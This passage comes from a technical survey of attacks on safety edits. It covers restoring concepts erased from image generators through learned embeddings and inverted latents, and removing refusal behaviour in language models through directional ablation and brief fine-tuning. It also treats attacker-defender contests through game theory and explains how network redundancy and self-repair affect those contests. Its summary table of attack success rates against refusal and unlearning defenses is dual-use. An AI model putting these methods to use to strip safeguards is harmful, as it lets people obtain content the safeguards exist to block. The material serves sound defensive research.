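Defenders responded by looking for restoring embeddings themselves. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, built a loop called RECE on top of UCE. In each round, they compute an embedding $c'$ that makes the edited matrices behave as the original ones did for the concept, then erase $c'$ with the UCE formula. The embedding also has a closed form:

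$$c' = \Big(\rho I + \sum_i W_i^{\text{new}\top} W_i^{\text{new}}\Big)^{-1}\Big(\sum_i W_i^{\text{new}\top} W_i^{\text{old}}\Big)\, c.$$

The sums run over all key and value matrices. The penalty $\rho$ keeps $c'$ short, because erasing a long embedding damages unrelated images.

A two-number example shows why UCE needs this repair. Suppose the old matrix is the identity, the concept is $c = (1, 0)$ and the replacement is $c^* = (0, 1)$. With a weight of 0.1 on staying close to the old matrix and no other concepts to preserve, UCE gives

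$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.09 & 0 \\ 0.91 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The concept's embedding now produces (0.09, 0.91), which is close to the replacement's output. But the embedding (11, −10) produces exactly (1, 0), the concept's original output. In the full model, UCE multiplies every key and value matrix by the same factor, and this factor is almost always invertible. An attacker who can supply any embedding can therefore undo the edit in all layers at once.

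More rounds don't remove this possibility, since each one multiplies the matrices by another factor of the same kind, but they can make the restoring embedding longer and less like that of any real prompt. With $\rho = 0.1$, RECE's formula gives about (0.50, −0.41) in the example, which produces only (0.05, 0.04). A restoring embedding can therefore still exist when the penalised formula fails to find one.

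In Stable Diffusion, Gong and colleagues ran five rounds on nudity and judged them from sample images instead of measuring attack success. The penalised embeddings from the first three rounds still restored the concept, but those from the last two didn't, so the researchers settled on three rounds to avoid needless damage. For artistic styles they used one round.

Image quality fell only slightly. FID, which measures how much a set of generated images differs from a reference set (lower is better), was 1.8 after UCE and 2.8 after RECE's three rounds, with the original model's images as the reference. When Gong and colleagues erased Van Gogh, RECE changed pictures in his style more than UCE did (0.31 against 0.25 on a scale of perceptual distance), and pictures in other artists' styles slightly more (0.08 against 0.05). RECE's protection against prompts for nudity was uneven. An attack that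 didn't use the model's weights succeeded 13.4% of the time, down from 33.1% with UCE alone, but an attack that did use them still succeeded 65.5% of the time, down from 79.6%.

*Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces AdvUnlearn, a method that runs the attack during training. In each of 1,000 iterations, the attacker takes 30 gradient steps to find a prompt prefix that makes the current model draw the concept being erased, and the defender then updates the model with the ESD loss on the resulting prompt.

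When Zhang and colleagues added the attacker directly to ESD to erase nudity, attack success fell from 73.2% to 43.5%, but ordinary images got worse, with FID on ordinary captions rising from 18.2 to 26.5. They then added a second loss term that keeps the model's predictions on 243 harmless prompts close to the original model's, and trained the text encoder instead of the U-Net. With both changes, attack success fell to 21.1% and FID was 19.3.

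AdvUnlearn worked better on styles and objects. An attack that changes a few tokens of the prompt recovered Van Gogh's style 2% of the time, compared with 36% after ESD, and a church 6% of the time, compared with 60%. FID rose from 16.7 in the original model to 17.0 after erasing the style and 18.1 after erasing the church. But learned embeddings recovered the style 28% of the time and the church 36%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the larger search space, since an embedding can take any value while a prompt must consist of real tokens.

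Because Zhang and colleagues trained only the text encoder, they could also move it into a closely related model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, where it lowered attack success on nudity from 95.7% to 16.2%. But once the weights are public, an attacker can put the original encoder back, since the U-Net is unchanged.

### Searching first and erasing once

Repeated erasure damages a model because each round starts from the result of the last. Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *STEREO*, use the rounds only to collect attacks. In the first stage, they alternate between erasing the concept and running textual inversion on the edited model, and keep the embedding from each round. They then discard the edited model, return to the original and erase the concept once, using all the collected embeddings. The training target in this second stage is

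$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(z_t) + \epsilon_{\text{anchor}} - \epsilon_{\text{erase}}.$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{erase}}$ is the average guidance towards the collected embeddings, and $\epsilon_{\text{anchor}}$ is guidance towards a prompt that shows the concept in a setting, such as "parachute in the sky". Subtracting "parachute" leaves mostly the sky, so the model learns what to draw instead.

Srivatsan and colleagues report results by stage only for nudity. The prompt attack in the table is Ring-A-Bell, which doesn't need the model's weights.

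| Stage | Prompt attack | Learned embedding | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90.5% | 94.7% | 14.1 |
| After the first erasure | 71.6% | 89.5% | 13.4 |
| After the last search round | 0% | 54.7% | 50.3 |
| Final erasure of the original model | 2.1% | 4.2% | 15.7 |

The repeated rounds stopped the prompt attack completely, but learned embeddings still worked more than half the time, and the model's images had badly deteriorated. The single final erasure was much more resistant to learned embeddings and preserved image quality much better.

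The defense needed only two collected embeddings, which took two search rounds. Textual inversion succeeded 46.3% of the time with no embeddings, 8.4% with one, and 4.2% with two, while FID rose from 11.6 to 13.1 and then 15.7. The anchor prompts mattered about as much. With two embeddings, the attack succeeded 41.1% of the time when the defense used a single anchor prompt and 4.2% when it used the full set of 200.

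The next table gives the success rate of learned embeddings for a style and for an object, the tench (a freshwater fish).

| Model | Van Gogh | Tench | FID, Van Gogh / tench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.0% | 97.2% | 14.1 / 14.1 |
| RECE | 55.2% | 93.6% | 14.2 / 13.8 |
| AdvUnlearn | 51.8% | 91.0% | 14.5 / 14.7 |
| STEREO | 17.0% | 9.8% | 16.2 / 16.5 |

For the tench, RECE and AdvUnlearn were hardly better than no defense. Zhang and colleagues had measured 24% for AdvUnlearn on the same object, so the result depends heavily on how the attacker trains the embedding. STEREO's advantage is clearer because Srivatsan and colleagues ran the same attack on every model. But STEREO's training uses textual inversion, so it was best prepared for this attack.

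*SuMa* (2025) also reports that STEREO resists learned embeddings, but finds that it reduces image quality. The paper's own method maps the directions that represent a concept onto those of a closely related concept, so that a request for a garbage truck produces a semi-trailer truck.

### Starting from a picture

All these defenses are designed for attacks through the text input. An attacker can instead use *inversion*, a procedure from image-editing programs. It runs the denoising process backwards from an existing picture to find a noisy latent that leads to that picture. The model can then start from this latent instead of random noise, even with an empty prompt.

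Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) compared the routes in *M-ErasureBench*. They erased ten kinds of object, including aeroplanes, cats and trucks, using ESD, UCE and Receler, which includes adversarial prompts in its training. The table shows how often an automatic detector found the erased object. The unedited model drew the object in 96.1% of images when the prompt named it.

| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
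|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial prompt | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Embedding learned on the original model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Embedding learned on the erased model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Latent from the original model, empty prompt | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Latent from the erased model, empty prompt | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

Receler's adversarial training stopped the kind of attack it covered, partly protected against learned embeddings, and gave almost no protection against inverted latents. Attackers also didn't always need the erased model's weights, since latents computed on the original model worked just as well against UCE.

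The last two rows are weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than they seem. The attacker starts with a picture of an aeroplane, and the latent preserves information about it, as Weng and colleagues acknowledge. Getting the aeroplane back may show only that the model can reconstruct a picture it receives, not that it could draw a new aeroplane. Repeating the missing-digit experiment with inverted latents would help to distinguish these two abilities. The results still matter to a company that offers image editing and has promised that its model won't produce the concept.

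Weng and colleagues propose IRECE, a repair applied while the model generates an image. At one denoising step, it uses the cross-attention layers to locate the part of the latent most associated with the erased concept, and replaces that part with fresh noise. With latents from the erased model and an empty prompt, recovery of the concept fell from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD, from 94.9% to 54.4% for UCE and from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler. The rest of the picture stayed largely the same. IRECE suits a hosted service better than a published model, because anyone who runs the model on their own computer can delete the extra step.

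### Concept centres and visual routes

Two defenses from 2026 change what the model learns to do in place of the concept. One of them, *AEGIS* (Li and colleagues, 2026), replaces the hand-picked target of earlier methods with an adversarially optimized one that approximates the center of the erased concept. This is meant to make erasure cover related descriptions as well as the original name. When the update that preserves other images would partly undo the erasure, the method projects out the conflicting component of that update and keeps the rest. *AEGIS* reports lower attack success than earlier methods, with equal or better image quality.

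Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, train on pairs of pictures instead. For Van Gogh, they generated 100 pictures in his style and used an image editor to make ten realistic versions of each, with the same content and layout. Let $z^{\text{src}}$ be the latent of the original picture and $z^{\text{ref}}$ that of its realistic counterpart. They add noise $\epsilon$ to the original, giving $z_t = \alpha_t z^{\text{src}} + \sigma_t \epsilon$, and train the model to predict

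$$\epsilon^{\text{redir}} = \frac{z_t - \alpha_t z^{\text{ref}}}{\sigma_t} = \epsilon + \frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t}\big(z^{\text{src}} - z^{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Suppose one entry of the latent is 3 in the Van Gogh picture and 1 in the realistic one, with $\alpha_t = 0.8$, $\sigma_t = 0.6$ and noise of 0.5. The noisy value is 2.7. An ordinary model would predict the true noise, 0.5, and recover 3. The new target is about 3.17, and removing that much noise gives the realistic value, 1.

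The model learns this prediction with both the original prompt and an empty one. The empty prompt is the important addition because earlier methods mostly changed how the model responded to words. Another loss term keeps the model's predictions on the realistic pictures unchanged. Training takes 1,000 updates and involves no search for attacks.

Xiang and colleagues tested the Van Gogh models against seven attacks, three of which appear below. The text-free attack, TINA+, uses inversion. FID is again measured on ordinary captions.

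| Model | Adversarial prompt | Learned embedding | Text-free inversion | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96% | 60% | 76% | 14.0 |
| ESD | 32% | 8% | 60% | 14.5 |
| RECE | 64% | 40% | 72% | 13.8 |
| AdvUnlearn | 2% | 44% | 68% | 14.1 |
| STEREO | 0% | 4% | 46% | 15.8 |
| VisualErase | 0% | 0% | 0% | 14.7 |

The text-based defenses failed against kinds of attack they had not trained against. AdvUnlearn stopped adversarial prompts but not learned embeddings, and STEREO stopped both but not inversion. VisualErase reduced the success rate of all seven attacks to zero for this style. When Xiang and colleagues used it to erase a celebrity's face, the most effective attack succeeded 8% of the time.

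Its success against learned embeddings is more impressive because its training didn't use them, whereas training with an empty prompt directly targets the text-free generation that TINA+ exploits. The zeros also show that inversion can fail to restore a style even when the attacker starts from a picture of it. The model may have lost the style, or it may have learned to turn Van Gogh pictures into realistic ones while keeping the style in its weights.

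Fine-tuning could help distinguish these explanations, but none of the seven attacks changes the weights. Pham and colleagues excluded fine-tuning from their test because they considered it a trivial way to restore a concept. Weng and colleagues cite a 2025 study by George and colleagues in which fine-tuning on a few samples revived erased concepts. Anyone who downloads a model can try fine-tuning on VisualErase.

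## How attacker class, order of moves and redundancy decide the outcome

VisualErase has withstood every attack so far for Van Gogh's style. A defense with such a record may be sound, or its testers may not have tried the attack that breaks it. Game theory helps tell these two cases apart because using it means stating which moves each side has and who moves last.

### The contest as a game

Let $s(a,d)$ again be the success of attack $a$ against defense $d$. The attacker tries to maximize $s$ and the defender tries to minimize it. The defender can use only defenses that leave the model useful, which rules out replacing every representation with zeros.

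If the defender moves first and the attacker replies, the best the defender can achieve is the *minimax* value, $\min_d \max_a s(a,d)$. If the attacker has to commit first, the result is $\max_a \min_d s(a,d)$. The two values always satisfy

$$\max_a \min_d s(a,d) \;\le\; \min_d \max_a s(a,d).$$

For any attack $a$ and defense $d$, the defender's best reply to $a$ holds the attacker to at most $s(a,d)$, and the attacker's best reply to $d$ achieves at least $s(a,d)$. The attacker therefore can't guarantee more by moving first than by moving second. Moving second can't hurt either player, because a player can always ignore the other's move. *Randomized truncation of quantum states* (2025), a physics paper that uses the same inequality, describes going second as a privilege.

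An *equilibrium* is a pair of moves from which neither side can gain by changing its own move alone. Such a pair exists only if the game has the same value whichever side moves first. Erasure against linear attackers has an equilibrium. Once LEACE has made the class averages equal, the best linear predictor is a constant guess. An attacker who had to commit first would also choose a constant guess, because no edit to the representation can make that guess worse.

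### A contest that goes round in circles

Some games have no equilibrium when each side must choose one fixed move. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with points on a line. Class A is at 0. Half of class B is at −1 and half at 1, and the two classes are equally common. The attacker may move each point by up to 1. The defender picks either the left classifier, which labels everything below −0.5 as class B, or the right classifier, which labels everything above 0.5 as class B.

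The attacker always moves class B to 0, where both classifiers mistake it for class A, so the attacker's only choice is where to move class A. The table gives the classifier's error rate.

| | Class A moves to −1 | Class A moves to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Left classifier | 100% | 50% |
| Right classifier | 50% | 100% |

Suppose the defender starts with the left classifier. The attacker sends class A to −1, and every prediction is wrong. The defender switches to the right classifier, which halves the error. The attacker then sends class A to 1, which raises the error to 100% again, so the defender returns to the left classifier and the cycle repeats. The measured error would always be 50% after the defender's move and 100% after the attacker's, however many rounds they play.

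Both sides can escape the cycle by choosing at random. If the defender tosses a coin to choose between the classifiers and the attacker can't see the result, the error is 75% wherever the attacker moves class A. If the attacker also tosses a coin, the defender can't get the error below 75%. Meunier and colleagues prove more generally that randomising closes the gap between the two values, under mild conditions on the loss. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) proves for a related game that no equilibrium exists when both sides play fixed moves, and that some random mixture of classifiers outperforms any single one.

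The practical gain from mixing networks has been small so far. On a standard set of small photographs, Meunier and colleagues found that mixtures of networks were just over 1% more accurate under attack than one adversarially trained network. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) adds that several general algorithms for finding random equilibria are impractical for this game or don't allow for the attacker's limited budget.

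The defender must also keep the attacker from controlling the coin toss. A company can do this if it hosts its model, but anyone who downloads the model can choose the outcome. Sometimes the defender doesn't need a coin toss. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) shows how to fix several draws of random noise in advance and take a majority vote, while keeping the performance of the randomised classifier. This wouldn't help in the example above, because a majority vote among copies of the two classifiers always agrees with one of them.

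### Replying to the last attack or to the worst one

In adversarial training, the attacker perturbs the data, the defender retrains on the result, and the two steps repeat. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) prove in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that this process can fail to converge even for a linear classifier.

Suppose one feature averages 0.5 in the positive class and −0.5 in the negative class, and the attacker may shift it by up to 1. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker lowers it in the positive class and raises it in the negative class. The averages become −0.5 and 0.5, so retraining makes the weight negative. The attacker then shifts the feature in the opposite direction from the original averages, which become 1.5 and −1.5, and retraining makes the weight positive again. Balcan and colleagues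 prove that the weight never keeps its sign from one round to the next. If there are enough such features and the penalty on large weights is strong enough, training doesn't converge.

This game still has an equilibrium in which neither player randomises. In the example, the attacker shifts the feature by 0.5 so that both classes average zero, and the classifier ignores the feature. Equal averages are also the condition for linear guardedness, so the attacker has in effect erased the feature. Players who take turns replying to each other miss this equilibrium because the attacker always uses the full budget against the current weights. A defender can reach the robust classifier by minimising the loss under the worst possible attack instead of the previous one. For linear models, the worst attack has a simple formula.

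The two examples score the defender differently. The game on a line counts errors, so the score jumps when a prediction goes from right to wrong. Balcan and colleagues use a convex loss. Meunier and colleagues prove that with a convex loss and a convex set of classifiers, the order of moves does not matter, even without randomising. They also warn that no convex loss is a good substitute for counting errors under attack.

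Neural networks usually fall outside these theorems. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that alternating gradient steps in such games can cycle or stop at points that aren't equilibria. This may be one reason adversarially trained encoders kept leaking information. LEACE, by contrast, solves for the worst linear attacker directly.

### Convergence within an attacker class

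An equilibrium depends on the moves the game allows. Giving the attacker new options can raise the maximum of $s(a,d)$ for any given defense but can't lower it. A contest that has ended may therefore start again, as happens with linear erasure once the attacker can use nonlinear classifiers.

Jin and colleagues treat a trained attacker's failure as evidence about that test only. The failure of every linear classifier is a stronger result, and statistical independence is stronger still.

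If the representation $R$ is independent of the concept $Z$, an attacker who sees only $R$ can learn nothing about $Z$, whatever their method or computing power. This guarantee does not cover an attacker who can also read another layer or who knows a related fact, such as a patient's diagnosis. It also does not cover knowledge stored in the weights, which relearning attacks can bring back.

An attacker who can change every weight without limit can replace the model altogether, so no refusal mechanism can withstand this class of attacker. Any claim that refusal is robust must therefore assume a limit on the attacker's access, effort, or tolerance for damage to the model.

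### Sixteen copies of one signal

Redundancy can take the form of many coordinates, many directions or many pathways, and these have different consequences.

For many coordinates, suppose a label $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and a layer copies it into 16 entries with independent normal noise:

$$x_i = y + 2n_i, \qquad i = 1,\dots,16,$$

where each $n_i$ has standard deviation 1. An attacker who averages $k$ entries gets $y$ plus noise of standard deviation $2/\sqrt{k}$. Guessing the sign of this average is correct with probability $\Phi(\sqrt{k}/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With all 16 entries the attacker is right 97.7% of the time, with 4 it is 84.1%, and with 1 it is 69.1%. A defender who deletes 12 of the 16 entries has therefore left most of the signal in place.

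Projection works far better. The class averages are $(1,\dots,1)$ and $(-1,\dots,-1)$, so they differ along a single direction. Projecting it out subtracts the average of all 16 entries from each one:

$$x_i - \bar{x} = (y + 2n_i) - (y + 2\bar n) = 2(n_i - \bar n).$$

The label cancels and leaves only noise, so no classifier can do better than guessing, even though 15 of the 16 dimensions remain. If the signal were a refusal that the defender wanted to keep, the 16 copies would not protect it against directional ablation.

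A signal occupies many directions when no single projection can remove it. If three classes have averages at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), removing any one direction leaves at least two of the averages different. For a label with two values, one projection is enough against linear attackers, because projecting out the difference between the two averages makes them equal. Additional directions then matter only if the opponent projects out the wrong one, or if a nonlinear attacker can use what remains.

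Pathways are separate computations that can each produce the behaviour. For example, an early layer might trigger a refusal, and a later layer might detect from the text that the request is harmful and trigger the refusal again. Erasing one representation doesn't stop a pathway that bypasses it. The number of directions also doesn't indicate how many pathways there are, as Coalson and Hong found with the model they trained without cumulative ablation.

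### Redundant neurons in trained networks

Trained networks are highly redundant across coordinates. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes on random subsets of the 2,048 neurons that feed an image classifier's output. A probe on 20% of the neurons came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy at recognising ten kinds of object. Different random subsets did about equally well.

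The amount of redundancy depended on the task. Keeping 90% of the full layer's accuracy required a tenth of the neurons for those ten kinds of object, half for a set with 100 kinds, and four fifths for 102 kinds of flower. Redundancy fell when the researchers retrained the network with a narrower layer. They say the redundancy arises because a large enough random subset of neurons captures about as much of the data's variation as the same number of principal components, the directions of greatest variation.

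Text models show a similar pattern. *Few Dimensions are Enough* (2025) reports that two well-chosen entries of BERT's output matched the full vector on all but two of the tasks tested. Redundancy was similar in models trained without dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) found little difference between shortening a text's vector to its first entries and shortening it to random ones.

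Nanda and colleagues also found more redundancy in a network trained on adversarially altered images. This finding and the finding that latent adversarial training concentrated refusal along fewer directions can both be true. In the 16-copy example, every coordinate carries the signal, and one direction contains all of it. Random-subset tests are a good reason not to erase a concept by deleting neurons, but they don't predict how well a projection will work.

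### Self-repair after ablation

Evidence about pathways comes mostly from experiments that remove part of a running model. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a seven-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a player is known for. They replaced one attention layer's output with that layer's output on a different prompt, then measured how strongly each later layer supported the model's original answer.

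A later attention layer often increased its support for the leading answer, and some late MLP layers, which normally weaken that answer, weakened it less. In the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost support. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout causes models to compensate in this way, but this model was trained without dropout.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads (the parallel units within an attention layer) in several families of models and used ordinary text. They defined self-repair as

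$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}.$$

A head's direct effect (DE) is the part of the logit, the model's score for the correct next token, that the head contributes directly. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3, which is called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many later layers, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Possibly 30% of it came from normalisation, because removing a head usually shortens the activation vector, and rescaling the vector then strengthens everything left in it. They thought self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

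Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose one. They argue that the components that seem to step in after an ablation were already working against the main signal beforehand. In their account, component $r$ contributes

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

to the answer. Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the main signal: 1 in normal operation, 0 when it is gone and −1 when it points to the opposite answer. If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the component is a *counterweight*.

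Suppose the main component contributes $5\lambda$ and a counterweight contributes $-2\lambda$, for a total of 3 at the normal value $\lambda = 1$. Removing the main signal brings both contributions to zero. The score falls by 3 rather than the 5 that the main component contributed, so Rushing and Nanda's formula gives a self-repair of 2, even though nothing remains to support the answer. A high self-repair score therefore doesn't establish redundancy. A counterweight can be a spare pathway only if $\text{own}_r$ is positive, so that it supports the answer without the main signal.

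Ahmad and colleagues tested the law in four models that judged whether statements were true. Of 81 components that the main signal could reach, 68 responded to it reliably, and 52 of those acted as counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the responses at intermediate strengths well. But they had chosen components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for a whole model.

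This kind of opposition is also common when nothing has been removed. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, and reverses more when the previous layer wrote more. Removing a layer's output would then leave the next layer with less to cancel. GPT-2 shows self-repair without this pattern, so corrections between neighbouring layers can't fully explain self-repair.

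### Spare pathways and how to find them

The clearest example of a spare pathway is in GPT-2's smallest version. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads help the model choose "Mary" over "John". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three lowers the model's margin between the names by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads take over. Removing the main and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Since most of the margin survives the first removal, loss of opposition alone can't explain this result.

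Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test in the same circuit were counterweights. The two accounts are compatible, because a head can oppose the main signal when that signal is present and still have its own source of information about the answer.

Backup heads make redundancy hard to measure before an attack. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look the same as an irrelevant component in every single-component measurement of the intact model. They therefore remove the main heads first and rank the others by how much their importance grows. This ranking identified the eight known backups with an AUC of 0.941, against 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. A defender can run such a test before release to predict how the model will respond to attacks on other parts. That would avoid inferring redundancy from the attack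 it is supposed to explain.

How much a model can restore also depends on how much the attacker removes. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) examines language models that pass the text through the same layers several times. In one of them, removing a single direction during the second pass changed none of the correct answers, because later passes reconstructed it. When ten directions were removed, later passes could not fully restore them. An attacker who ablates the refusal direction at every layer and token gives the model no chance to rebuild that direction.

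Models do not always have spare pathways. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports removing the circuit that distinguishes living from non-living things in four models, then searching for backups. The search found almost none, though it could have missed a backup spread over many weak connections.

### The contests compared

Image generators also have redundancy in their inputs, because many descriptions can produce the same picture. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that an erased category can reappear when a prompt names one of its subtypes or a variant with added attributes. Erasing a set of related objects one after another worked better than erasing them all at once.

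The table lists who moved last in the main tests of each defense. The fail-closed models appear separately because their best-known result comes from a test in which the attacker didn't adapt.

| Contest | Attacker class | Last mover | Who gains from redundancy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained encoders | Small neural networks | Attacker | Attacker | Training adversary at 49.0% on race, fresh attacker at 56.0% |
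| Iterative nullspace projection | Linear classifiers | Attacker | Neither, within the class | Linear classifier at 49.3% on gender, small neural network at 85.0% |
| LEACE | Linear predictors with convex losses | Makes no difference | Neither, within the class | Converges in one step if the class averages are known exactly |
| Nonlinear erasure | Neural networks, kernel and nearest-neighbour classifiers | Attacker | Attacker | Close to guessing on gender, up to 57.3% on race where guessing scores 50.1% |
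| Latent adversarial training | Prompts, and activation changes within a budget | Attacker | Defender | Adversarial strings fell from 19.7% to 0.9% success on Llama 3, but ablation still removed most refusals on Llama 2 |
| Decoys and other defenses of refusal | Repeated estimation and ablation of directions | Attacker | Defender | Attacks reached 58–75% success within eight estimates |
| Fail-closed refusal | Ablation of the ten training directions | Defender | Defender | 1% attack success, but 17% with one newly found direction |
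| Unlearning with RMU | Brief fine-tuning | Attacker | Attacker | Ten harmless examples restored about 92% of the lost biology accuracy |
| Concept erasure in image generators | Prompts, learned embeddings and inverted latents | Attacker | Attacker | Most defenses failed on untrained input routes; VisualErase held for one style, with fine-tuning untested |
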